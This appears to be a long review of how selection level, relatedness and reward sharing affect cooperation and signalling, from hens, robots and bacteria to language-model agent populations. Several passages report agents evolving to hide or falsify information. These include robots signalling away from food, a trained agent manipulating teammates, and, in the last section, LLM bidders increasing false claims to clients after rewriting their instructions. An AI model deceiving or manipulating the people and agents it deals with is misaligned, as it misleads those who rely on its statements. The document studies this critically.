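Commercial breeders often keep candidate hens in single cages to record their eggs, so they cannot select them by group performance. Ellen and colleagues describe a programme at a breeding company that judged each hen by the survival of relatives kept in family cages. For software agents, the equivalent would be to judge a policy by how well a team of its copies performs. In three generations where the company also bred a line for low survival, the line bred for high survival lived 26 to 29 days longer than the low line. But compared with an unselected control, the high line lived 13 days longer in one generation, 12 days shorter in another and 19 days longer in a third. Ellen and colleagues consider these results consistent with theory on average, but the model predicted gains of only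 a few days per generation, which is small compared with the variation between generations.

Selecting whole families leaves fewer of them in the population, which leads to inbreeding and reduces the variation that later selection needs. These short experiments barely show this problem. For quail, Muir and colleagues calculate that putting 20% of the weight on the group would give nearly the best response, with less inbreeding than pure group selection. An evolutionary program that copies whole teams would lose variety in the same way, unless it kept many teams or mutated the copies enough.

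### Clones and mixed teams on three tasks

Robot designers can fill a team with clones, which animal breeders cannot do with a cage of hens. *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) compares foraging robots evolved under all four combinations of clone or mixed teams and individual or team selection. Members of a mixed team were no more alike than robots from different teams. Each population had 100 teams of ten simulated robots, and the researchers ran every combination 20 times on each of three tasks, with each run lasting 300 generations.

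In the first task, the arena contained small tokens that one robot could push to the target area for a point. The second task had four large tokens, each needing at least two robots to push it, and every delivery gave a point to all ten members of the team. The third task combined six small tokens with four large ones, under the same scoring. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, point out that in this task a robot gained no more from pushing a large token than from pushing a small one, although the large one was harder to deliver.

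| Task | Ranking by team score | Ranking after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Small tokens | 1. Mixed teams, individual selection; 2. Clones; 3. Mixed teams, team selection | 1. Clones, and mixed teams with individual selection; 2. Mixed teams, team selection |
| Large tokens | 1. Clones; 2. Mixed teams | 1. Clones; 2. Mixed teams, individual selection; 3. Mixed teams, team selection |
| Both | 1. Clones; 2. Mixed teams | 1. Clones; 2. Mixed teams, individual selection; 3. Mixed teams, team selection |

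(Where the table does not name a form of selection, the two forms did not differ significantly.)

The corrections equalize the number of genomes and the number of tests per genome. A population of 100 clone teams contains 100 different genomes, while 100 mixed teams contain 1,000, so mixed teams search more widely. When Waibel and colleagues repeated the experiments with both numbers equal, mixed teams with individual selection lost their lead on small tokens. The private-skill column of the earlier table shows the resulting ranking, in which only team selection of random teams does badly.

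The other complication is how points are credited. In the large-token task every member gets the same score whatever it does, so individual and team selection of mixed teams are equivalent. The corrected versions of the two tasks with large tokens gave five points to each of the two robots that delivered a token and nothing to the rest. Individual selection of mixed teams then did better than team selection, but still worse than clones. Waibel and colleagues suggest that robots in mixed teams had a harder problem than clones, because they had to coordinate with nine different partners who changed in every generation rather than with one kind of partner.

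In the task with both kinds of token, before the corrections, mixed teams had similar total scores under both forms of selection. Under individual selection, their robots collected mostly small tokens. Under team selection, they collected a larger proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones, as did clones under both forms of selection. This fits the signs in the cooperation column, where random teams lose cooperators under individual selection and gain them under team selection. Team selection preserved cooperation but improved the robots' skills so slowly that the mixed teams scored no higher in total.

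Waibel and colleagues also changed the scoring in the middle of a run. For 300 generations, mixed teams under individual selection received five points for each robot that delivered a large token, and they learned to favour large tokens. The program then divided the same ten points equally among all team members. By generation 500 the robots favoured small tokens and the team's score had fallen significantly. They still pushed some large tokens because their simple networks could not reliably tell the two sizes apart.

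This result is consistent with the earlier finding that sharing reward helps cooperation. In the earlier formula, reward sharing applies to everything an agent earns. Here, the program shared only the reward for cooperating, and robots kept every point they earned from small tokens. Delivering a large token had earned each of the two robots five points. With sharing, it earned them one point each, and their idle teammates also got one each. If a designer shares only the credit for joint work, agents have more reason to work for themselves.

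Waibel and colleagues conclude that clones are a safe choice if the designer cannot tell how much cooperation a task will need, and they advise against using team selection on mixed teams. The group's experiments on robot signalling suggested the same. Both conclusions apply to tasks in which every member can do the same job. Differences between members can help when a team needs specialists, although clones can also take on different roles if their circumstances differ.

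### Why team selection of mixed teams is slow

A mixed team's total score is weak evidence of how good any one member is. In random teams of ten, an agent's nine teammates account for nine-tenths of the variation in the total. Selecting whole teams therefore discards good agents whose teams did badly and copies bad agents whose teams did well.

The size of the slowdown depends on how the program chooses teams. A private skill spreads 1/n as fast as under individual selection, or a tenth as fast for teams of ten, when the program draws teams in proportion to their scores, as in the robot experiment. If the program instead keeps a fixed top fraction of teams, the skill spreads 1/√n as fast as it would if the program kept the same fraction of individual agents. *Associative Effects* reports that, for groups of two with no social effects, group selection achieves about 71% of the response to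 individual selection. For teams of ten, it would be 32%. Ranking reduces the slowdown because the program picks the best teams even when the differences between them are small.

A designer who wants mixed teams can also test each agent in several random teams and rank agents by the average score of the teams they were on. The differences between teammates then partly cancel out. With m tests in teams of n, the speed for a private skill becomes

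1 / √(1 + (n − 1)/m)

of what individual selection achieves. For teams of ten, nine tests raise it from 32% to 71%, at nine times the cost in test runs. Cooperation still benefits, because each test counts what the agent does for the whole team. Muir's family cages solve the same problem by making teammates more alike, so that a good cage is more likely to contain good hens.

### A reward function shared by the team

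Clone teams test fewer policies, which can leave a population stuck with a mediocre one. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tried making teammates alike only in what they found rewarding. Their agents played five-player versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Each agent had a policy network that chose its actions, and most also had a reward network with two hidden neurons. The reward network took as input how much reward each of the five players had recently received and computed a positive or negative bonus, which the program added to the agent's own reward during learning.

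The policies learned by reinforcement within each game, and population-based training copied the better ones between games. The program repeatedly drew five players from a population of 50 policies for each of 500 parallel games. Wang and colleagues compared two ways to evolve the reward networks. In the first, each agent had its own reward network, and the program judged the agent by its own return, which was the apples it collected minus any penalties. In the second, the reward networks formed a separate population. For each game, the program drew one network from this population and gave it to all five players. It judged the network by the players' total return but still judged each policy by its own return.

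They also compared random matching with assortative matching, where the program ranked agents by recent cooperativeness and grouped those with adjacent ranks. In Clean Up, it measured cooperativeness by how long an agent had spent cleaning in its last game. In Harvest, it measured how far the agent's return had fallen below the average of all players.

| Reward network | Matching | Total reward in Clean Up | Total reward in Harvest |
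|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| One for each agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One for each agent | Assortative | High | High |
| One shared by all five players | Random | High | High |

With separate networks and random matching, selection favours reward networks that make their own agent selfish, since a network that makes its agent generous helps four competitors. Grouping cooperative agents together removes much of that disadvantage. When all five players share a reward network, it has no competitors in the game. The players are clones at the level of the reward network, so R is 1, although their policies vary as much as in any random team. The best shared networks did as well as a hand-designed reward that penalises inequality.

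Assortative matching without a reward network did not improve total reward, even though cooperative agents met one another, which should have helped the program copy them. The likely reason is the transmission term, since every policy kept learning from its own apples between copying events. Evolving the reward function avoids this conflict between selection and learning because it changes what the policies learn to do.

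The experiment can't show whether shared networks succeeded because they were selected on the group's return or because they were shared. If all five players use the same reward network, their individual returns add up to the group's return, so judging the network by either gives the same result. Waibel and colleagues saw the same equivalence in clone teams. Isolating the level of selection would require a condition that Wang and colleagues did not include, in which each player has its own reward network and every network is judged by the group's return. The Price equation predicts that this condition would favour generous networks, but slowly, as with other mixed teams. Wang and colleagues also note that their design is not a standard case of multilevel selection, because the policies keep moving from one reward network to another.

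The evolved networks differed between the games. In Clean Up, one of the two hidden neurons had almost no influence, and Wang and colleagues interpret the result as a simple bonus for other players' rewards. In Harvest, both neurons had large weights with opposite signs, perhaps because agents also needed to keep others from taking too many apples. A designer who fixed one formula for both games in advance could easily have missed this difference.

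Another version of the reward network used the agents' predictions of their future rewards instead of the rewards they had recently received. It was less stable and generally did worse, probably because the predictions were poor early in training. Both versions assume that every agent has accurate information about the others, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding noise or even deception next. The assortative matching also relied on a measure of cooperation that agents had no particular reason to fake. In Harvest, that measure would have ranked an agent that was merely bad at collecting apples as highly cooperative.

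## When does selection teach agents to hide information?

Telling teammates about a find helps them, so by Hamilton's rule it spreads when their gain, multiplied by their relatedness to the teller (r), exceeds what the teller loses, and silence spreads when that product is smaller. Lying, like other selfish acts, spreads when the liar gains more than r times what the others lose. Among strangers r is zero, so any gain from silence or lying is enough for it to spread.

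*The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) describes great tits that give false alarm calls to scare other birds away from crowded feeding sites, and ravens that lead rivals to hiding places that contain no food. Mitri calls a signal deceptive if it leaves receivers worse off than if they had not noticed it.

However, lying works only if other agents respond to the signal, and they respond only while doing so benefits them. If they stop, honest reports lose their effect too. We therefore have to track senders and receivers together.

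### Rough messages between agents with different aims

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel solved a version of this joint problem for rational players in 1982. A sender observes a number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and sends a message to a receiver, who cannot see x and picks a number y. The receiver wants y to equal x, while the sender wants y to equal x + d, where d is the sender's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between y and its own target. The message is cheap talk, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) defines as costless and uncommitted communication.

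If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would always exaggerate by d, so exact reports cannot last. Rough ones can. Suppose the sender says only which of several ranges x falls in, and the receiver picks the middle of that range. Let two neighbouring ranges, of widths L₁ and L₂, meet at the point t. A sender who observes exactly t must have no reason to prefer either message, so its target t + d has to lie halfway between the two midpoints, t − L₁/2 and t + L₂/2. This gives

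L₂ = L₁ + 4d

Each range must be 4d wider than the one below it, so only a few ranges fit between 0 and 1. The most informative equilibria are:

| Bias d | Ranges the sender can distinguish | Share of the variance in x that the message removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7, with widths from 0.02 to 0.26 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47 and 0.47–1 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 0–0.3 and 0.3–1 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 0–0.1 and 0.1–1 | 27% |
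| 0.25 or more | none | 0% |

When the bias is 0.25 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them. Babbling is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias, because the sender can't gain by informing a receiver that ignores its messages, and the receiver can't gain by using messages that mean nothing.

Reward sharing reduces the bias directly. If the two players form a team and share a fraction s of their rewards, each gives a weight of 1 − s/2 to its own loss and s/2 to the other's. The sender's best y becomes x + (1 − s/2)d, the receiver's becomes x + (s/2)d, and the gap between them is

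(1 − s)d

Sharing shrinks the within-team term by this same factor. A pair with a bias of 0.4 cannot communicate at all without sharing. Communication becomes possible when s exceeds 0.375, and at s = 0.5 the pair's messages can remove 27% of the variance. If each agent weights the other's payoff by their relatedness r, the gap becomes d(1 − r)/(1 + r), so the gap between full siblings would be a third of the gap between strangers.

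Signals can also be credible for other reasons. Under biology's handicap principle, a signal of quality stays honest if producing it burdens high-quality individuals less than others. A receiver may also be able to check the message. *Verification Required* (2026) contrasts cheap talk with disclosure games, where the information is fully verifiable.

### Robots that could signal food

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues tested the effects of relatedness and the level of selection together. Each population had 100 colonies of ten simulated robots, which foraged in a square arena. Food and poison were near opposite corners and both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving over the coloured paper underneath. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was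 at the poison.

Each robot could also switch on a ring of blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no direct penalty, but revealing the food could still reduce a robot's own chance to feed, because only eight of the ten robots could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away. A small neural network with random initial weights controlled both the driving and the light, so the robots' initial responses to blue light were random.

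The program took parents from the best 200 of the 1,000 robots under individual selection, and from the best 20 colonies under colony selection. It then filled each new colony with either ten clones (r = 1) or ten unrelated robots (r = 0). Floreano and colleagues ran all four combinations 20 times for 500 generations, and repeated them with the blue lights disabled.

| Colony | Selection | What the robots evolved to do | Food gathering compared with no lights |
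|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony | Light up near food (12 runs) or near poison (8 runs) | Better |
| Clones | Individual | Light up near food or near poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Colony | Light up near food or near poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Individual | Light up away from food | Worse |

Signalling became useful in the three treatments without a within-team term, and harmful in the one where robots competed with unrelated teammates.

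The three successful treatments did not work equally well. Among runs that evolved a poison signal, clones under colony selection lit up 82% of the time when they detected poison, compared with 18% for clones selected individually and 24% for unrelated robots selected by colony. The low figure for unrelated robots is expected, since team selection works slowly on mixed teams. The low figure for clones selected individually is more surprising, because both forms of selection gave clones the same result in the earlier table. But that table did not account for luck. A single robot's score depends partly on where it starts and which robots block its way, and averaging over ten clones removes much of this noise. Luck probably also explains why clones foraged better under colony selection than under individual selection even without lights.

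Populations could also stay with the less effective of two honest signalling systems. Among clones under colony selection, colonies that signalled food scored 260 on average and colonies that signalled poison 197, yet no run switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. A robot that lit up near food would have driven away teammates that fled from blue light.

In 17 of the 20 runs of the harmful treatment, robots still drove towards blue light, although their teammates lit up mainly when far from food. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the light was a useful guide at first because robots flashed at random and gathered around the food. Once robots had evolved to follow it, others could exploit this by lighting up elsewhere, which reduced the crowd at the food.

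### Why some information survived

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed this process generation by generation in unrelated robots selected individually. They began with robots that had to flash at random half of the time. Even these random flashes revealed where the food was, because robots that found it stayed there and their flashes clustered around it. Biologists call such an accidental source of information a cue, and use the word signal only for behaviour that evolved because of its effect on others.

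When the flashing could also evolve, the cue lasted only briefly. The researchers measured information on a scale from 0, where blue light comes equally from all directions relative to the food, to 1, where its direction is fully predictable. The measure peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16 and fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 52, robots were less likely to light up near food than near poison. They had come to flash less overall, and least near food, which looks more like withholding information than sending false signals.

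The receivers' attraction to blue light kept rising until about generation 36, 20 generations after the information had begun to fall, and then declined. But neither the information nor the attraction reached zero in 500 generations. The information index would also count light that reliably pointed away from food, but the robots kept approaching the light, so it probably still pointed toward food.

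Mitri and colleagues explain the remainder by a feedback between hiding food and following the light. A robot that lights up near food loses some of it only if others come. As robots hid the food, blue light became a poorer guide to it, fewer robots followed the light, and those that lit up lost less food. Meanwhile, random mutations kept producing robots that lit up near food. In the Price equation, the selection term shrinks until the transmission term balances it.

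The evidence for this balance is reasonable but not overwhelming. The pressure to hide rose with the robots' attraction to light, as expected, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. In a separate test, the researchers cut mutation and recombination a hundredfold from generation 250. Signalling near food fell from 12% of the time to 8%, but the information did not fall, because the robots also became better foragers and more of them gathered at the food. An agent has to be at the food to feed, even if it keeps its light off.

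Weak selection also left the population very mixed. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light, and another third followed it more than twice as strongly as the average robot. A designer who tested a few of these robots could easily have concluded that the whole population was honest or that it was silent.

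### Intermediate relatedness

The 2007 experiment compared only clones and strangers. A follow-up, *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2011), used groups of eight robots with the same five mixtures of clones as the test of Hamilton's rule. Six robots could feed at once, and selection was always individual. Each mixture had 30 separate populations.

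As relatedness rose, signals became more reliable (a correlation of 0.58) and the robots found more food (0.64). In a control experiment where the robots could not see blue light, relatedness made no significant difference to their foraging, so the advantage of relatives came from communication.

Reliability rose gradually, whereas food sharing in the earlier robots jumped from low to high where r passed c/b. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the robots at the food share its six places equally. While fewer than six are feeding, another arrival takes nothing from the signaller, so any relatedness above zero favours a signal. Once six are feeding, a seventh adds no food, and the signaller loses one-seventh of its intake, which is c. The newcomer gains six-sevenths and the other five lose five-sevenths between them, so b is also one-seventh, and even among clones rb only equals c. The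 critical relatedness therefore moves from 0 to 1 when the places fill up, and a robot that cannot count its neighbours has to settle on a compromise.

Unrelated robots that could see blue light found less food than unrelated robots that could not. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to the loss of information that the light would otherwise have provided by accident. That loss explains why the signals were less reliable, but not why the robots that couldn't see the light found more food, since they could not have used the information anyway. They more likely did better because misleading lights could not affect them.

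The follow-up also tested the common practice in animal research of treating frequent signalling as honest signalling. Signalling frequency did not correlate significantly with relatedness. More frequent signalling was associated with better foraging among clones but worse foraging among unrelated robots, while more reliable signalling was associated with better foraging at every level of relatedness above zero. The results were similar when robots lost 4% of a food point for each moment their light was on. The handicap principle would not have predicted a change, since the penalty was the same whether or not the signal was honest.

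### Signalling bacteria

Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, tested the effect of relatedness on signalling in a living organism, the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The bacterium releases a signal molecule that builds up when many cells are close together. Cells that take it up make more of the signal and release enzymes that digest protein outside the cell, where neighbours can use the products. A cell that neither signals nor responds saves the resources this takes and can still feed on the protein its neighbours digest.

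The researchers grew each population in ten tubes, starting each tube with the descendants of one, two or ten founding cells. After 24 hours, they mixed the tubes and picked the next founders from the mixture, so tubes that had grown well supplied more of them. They kept five populations per treatment going for 20 rounds, or about 120 bacterial generations.

Expression of the signal gene rose above its starting level with one founder per tube, did not change significantly with two, and fell with ten. Enzyme production and growth followed the same pattern. The rise with one founder rules out the possibility that signalling was declining in every treatment and fell fastest with ten founders, where selection is more efficient because the effective population is larger.

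An earlier model had predicted that, at intermediate relatedness, cells would signal more but respond less, coercing their neighbours into producing enzymes for them. Popat and colleagues confirmed that this strategy could benefit a cell. A mutant without the signalling system outgrew normal cells in a mixed culture, and its advantage increased when they added artificial signal. But no coercive cells evolved, probably because taking up the signal also stimulates a cell to make it, so a mutation that weakens the response tends to weaken the signal too. An agent that uses the same network weights to send and interpret messages may face a similar constraint.

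In another treatment, the researchers added artificial signal to single-founder tubes throughout the experiment, so that its concentration no longer reflected how many cells were present. These bacteria evolved to express the signal gene less, as expected if unreliable information makes signalling less valuable. They may also have been saving effort, since the tubes already contained plenty of signal and the bacteria's enzyme production did not change.

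### Agents that learn what to say

Gradient learners that choose their messages separately have an r of zero, so only their rewards can give them a reason to inform one another. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) compared agents that kept their own rewards with agents that shared them fully. Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and neither knew how much the other valued each item. They took turns proposing a division, and received nothing if neither accepted in time. In one condition, the agents could not see each other's proposals, only strings of arbitrary symbols that did not bind the sender.

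Selfish agents did not learn to use these symbols. They mostly repeated a single symbol, and obtained 75% of the highest possible joint reward with the symbols and 77% with no communication. Agents that received the pair's joint reward obtained 99% with the symbols, but they already obtained 95% with no communication because they no longer competed for items they did not value. Most of the improvement therefore had little to do with language, although Cao and colleagues conclude that language needs cooperation to emerge.

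Selfish agents could also use reliable messages. They obtained 87% when they could see each other's proposals as well as the symbols. Unlike a symbol, a proposal bound its sender if the other agent accepted it.

Later experiments tested cases between full cooperation and full competition. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) varied the conflict between sender and receiver in steps. It found that agents trained with standard learning algorithms communicated in proportion to how far their interests agreed, even when they were partly in competition. The game took place on a circle, and nobody had worked out the equilibria for that case, so the researchers could not say how much communication to expect.

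Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, could make that comparison because they used Crawford and Sobel's game, with x limited to six values. The sender and receiver each kept a table of estimated rewards and explored less over time. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5, and most ended at or very close to an equilibrium. The messages carried less information as the bias grew. Where the bias was too large for exact reports to last, they carried about as much information as in the best or second-best equilibrium. With six values, babbling is the only equilibrium above a bias of 0.3, a slightly higher threshold than in the continuous game.

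Condorelli and Furlan add that these learners resemble people, who they say communicate slightly less than the best equilibrium allows. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) says that human senders communicate too much, though both papers cite the same 2006 experiment by Cai and Wang. The learners' resemblance to people is therefore less certain than how they compare with equilibrium.

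### A language that keeps changing

The outcome depends on how fast the receiver learns. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies the same game with a sender that uses Q-learning and a receiver that always knows the sender's current strategy and responds optimally. The sender's message probabilities follow the same kind of replicator equation that Galstyan derived.

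With no bias, babbling was unstable. If the sender uses one message slightly more often for a particular x, the receiver's response to that message moves towards x, which brings the sender more reward and reinforces the habit. With 21 possible values of x, the agents always obtained at least 98% of the value of perfect information.

They never reached 100% in the main simulations, even when they started with a perfect language. Because the sender occasionally explores, the receiver can't be sure that a message means what it usually means, so it cautiously picks a number nearer the middle. The sender learns to compensate by exaggerating, and values near 0 or 1 end up sharing messages. Full reward sharing removes the reason to mislead, but exploration can still reduce the information that gets through. Reducing the randomness of the sender's choices very slowly nearly always led to a perfect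 language.

With a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, learning never settled. The sender used one message for all the highest values of x. Below a cutoff, it distinguished nearly every value but kept changing its vocabulary, because it learned to signal each value with a message that had meant a higher one. As these messages lost their old meanings, others fell out of use and later took on new meanings. The receiver kept up with every change, so both players did better on average than in the best equilibrium in the table above. Reducing randomness more slowly, which helped when there was no bias, eventually made the sender worse off.

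These biases are small enough to allow some communication in equilibrium, so the simulations don't show whether a fast receiver would also help when the conflict is stronger. Calvano and colleagues expect less information to get through if the receiver learns more slowly than the sender. The results for unrelated robots are consistent with that, since the robots' attraction to blue light was still growing while the light was becoming less informative.

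A receiver that cannot learn is the easiest to exploit. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper, describes teams of agents that shared a message channel and first learned to cooperate. The researchers then fixed the team's policies and trained one self-interested agent among them, which learned to send messages that manipulated the others. In the robot experiments, receivers reduced the benefit of concealment by following the light less, but a team with fixed policies cannot respond this way.

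Learning agents can also appear to communicate when they don't. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) trained agents on simple games in which each agent sent a message before acting. The messages appeared to carry information, but the pattern remained when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. A sender's message can match its next action because the same network produces both. When the agents' interests partly agreed, they usually settled on one action and had nothing to tell each other. When the payoffs changed at random every round, they had something to communicate and began to use the channel. A test for concealment therefore needs a task in which one agent knows something the others need, and it needs to compare how well the others do with that agent's real messages and with scrambled ones.

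## What happens when the agents are language models?

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights and on its prompt, the written instructions it receives before a task. Agents can differ in either and pass either on to new agents. Training on a reward changes the weights, but prompts are much easier to copy and change, so most experiments on populations of language-model agents work with prompts. Some experimenters instead have a model write a complete strategy in advance, then study which strategies people would copy.

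*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reported an early experiment of this kind. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), the agents in that experiment played a repeated donor game for ten generations. The better-performing half survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that the models might simply tend to rewrite strategies in one direction. That tendency belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, and their design could not separate it from selection.

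### Users who copy better-paid users

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines which assistants would spread if people copied whoever earned more. The researchers used three small commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They prompted each model to describe a strategy in words, with either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude, and then to translate it into a short program. For every game, they collected 512 programs for each combination of model and attitude.

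They then simulated 512 users, each with one model and one attitude. In every generation, the users' programs played 20-round games in random groups. Each user then picked one random peer and copied that peer's model and attitude with a probability that rose with the difference in their payoffs. Users who switched received a new program from the matching set, so they inherited an attitude but not a particular strategy. Each simulation ran for 2,000 generations, and the researchers averaged the results from the last 100 generations across 100 runs.

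They studied three games: a public goods game, one in which half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and one with a shared resource that regrows. Welfare here runs from 0% for the lowest total reward the group could obtain to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
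| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection probably kept the Collective attitude common in small groups. By chance, some groups of four consist entirely of Collective agents, and if those groups do well enough, users will copy Collective agents even though these do worse in mixed groups.

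This explanation can be checked with the Price equation, though the paper does not do so. In the public goods game, the program doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the group. A contributor in a group of four gives up 1 and gets 0.5 back, so contributing loses 0.5 per round. In a group of 64, it loses 0.97. The groups are random, so relatedness is zero, and agents that always contribute should lose in both cases.

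Mutation has the opposite effect, but it is weak. It changes a user's attitude with a probability of 0.25% per generation, which on its own would keep the Collective share at 50%. Suppose Collective agents always contributed and Selfish agents never did. With a Collective share of 40% and groups of four, copying would reduce that share by about 3 percentage points per generation, and mutation would restore 0.05 points. The share would settle at about 2%.

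### Why conditional strategies do better in small groups

A typical Collective program from GPT-5.4 Mini contributes in the first round, and after that only if at least half the group contributed in the previous round. Gemini's Collective programs are closest to a stricter rule, in which an agent contributes in the first round and continues only if all three others contributed in the previous round.

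The next table applies the Price equation to 20 rounds of the public goods game, played by a large population divided into random groups. Half the agents never contribute. The other half either always contribute or follow the strict rule, which in a group of 64 requires all 63 others to have contributed.

| Contributors' strategy | Group size | Between-team term | Within-team term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
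| Always contribute | 4 | +1.25 | −3.75 | −2.50 |
| Strict rule | 4 | +0.66 | −0.19 | +0.47 |
| Always contribute | 64 | +0.08 | −4.92 | −4.84 |
| Strict rule | 64 | +0.004 | −0.246 | −0.24 |

The strict rule shrinks the between-team term, because only one group in 16 consists entirely of contributors and keeps cooperating. It reduces the within-team loss far more, because a defector can exploit the others for only one round. In groups of four, the rule spreads once about 30% of the population follows it. In groups of 64, about 95% must follow it, because a single defector ends cooperation for everyone.

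Group selection therefore fairly describes what happens in small groups, in that the between-team term can outweigh the within-team term. But random grouping would not achieve this if agents contributed unconditionally. Tonini and Galke (2025) apply a related idea from research on human cooperation to language-model agents. The idea is that repeated interaction and competition between groups reliably sustain cooperation only in combination.

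Weak selection also contributed to the 40%. The Collective share in groups of four was 53% when Willis and colleagues made users a quarter as sensitive to payoff differences, and 18% when they made users four times as sensitive. Mutation alone would give 50%, so a share of 40% means selection was working slightly against the Collective attitude. The share stayed at 40% when each agent played 16 games per generation instead of four, as the Price equation would predict, because extra games even out luck without changing average payoffs.

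The share of Collective users is also an imperfect measure of cooperation. In the shared-resource game with groups of four and strong selection, only 12% of users were Collective, yet welfare was 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini's Selfish programs, which manage the resource well in small groups, so a designer who tracked only the instructions would have concluded that cooperation was collapsing.

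### One group or many

A population with only one team has no between-team term. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that can change which model spreads. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the team's total falls short of 120, everyone risks losing their remaining savings. Within a team, a player who contributes less than another never has a lower expected payoff, because all six face the same risk.

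The researchers measured the payoffs of five commercial models in mixed groups and calculated which model would take over if agents copied better-paid agents. In a population of six agents who all play together, the calculation favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributes 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. When the risk of losing everything was 90%, populations selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random.

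In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes exactly its fair share almost every time. The switch to Gemini came at populations of only seven or eight. A missing contribution is very harmful in this game. Five Gemini agents with one Qwen agent reached the target in 11 of 30 games, while six Gemini agents always reached it. Agents that meet many fair contributors therefore gain a large advantage, which affects selection once the program compares agents across groups. At low risk, Qwen won in both populations. Huynh and colleagues point out that population size also affects the random part of the takeover process, so the comparison does not isolate the level of selection.

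They also summarise a more direct comparison, *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel and colleagues, 2026). Prompts evolved under individual selection collapsed into defection, while those evolved under group selection stayed prosocial, as the robot and poultry experiments would suggest.

Models can also choose whom to imitate. *When groups attract* (2026) asked six language models to choose among imitating successful individuals, imitating successful groups, and using both kinds of information. The models favoured using both, whether they were contributors or non-contributors. They were less likely to contribute when the prompt gave them an individual-oriented identity than when it gave them either of the other two identities.

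In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents on a network played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and their prompts evolved over 100 generations in English, French or Hindi. Cooperation persisted in every language and network, but its stability depended heavily on how the agents were connected.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Language-model agents can also change without copying between agents. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder was given its own true costs, skills and deadlines, and often neither could meet all the client's requirements. GPT-4o played the client and received only the bidders' statements. Another GPT-4o agent had access to the bidders' true profiles and counted the false claims.

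After one session of five rounds, one bidder reflected on the result and rewrote its instructions. On the neutral path, the researchers told it only to find a better strategy. On the honesty-guided path, they told it not to lie, because a bidder caught lying would ruin its reputation. On the deception-guided path, they encouraged it to deceive.

| Path | Bidders | Contracts won, before and after | Turns with a false claim, before and after |
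|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, deception not mentioned | Average of six models | 6% → 37% | 48% → 63% |
| Neutral, deception allowed | Average of six models | 7% → 41% | 67% → 76% |
| Neutral, deception allowed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% → 46% | 72% → 82% |
| Honesty-guided, deception allowed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% → 100% | 72% → about 40% |
| Neutral, deception allowed | Kimi K2 | 0% → 30% | 64% → 70% |
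| Deception-guided, deception allowed | Kimi K2 | 0% → 90% | 64% → 70% |

(On the guided paths, the figures after the update cover ten of the scenarios; all figures before it cover all 50.)

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace, but their experiment doesn't test this. No agent left more copies than another, so the whole change falls in the transmission term. There was also only one update, and the opponent and the client did not adapt. Earlier results on robots and message-sending agents suggest that receivers who cannot learn are especially easy to exploit.

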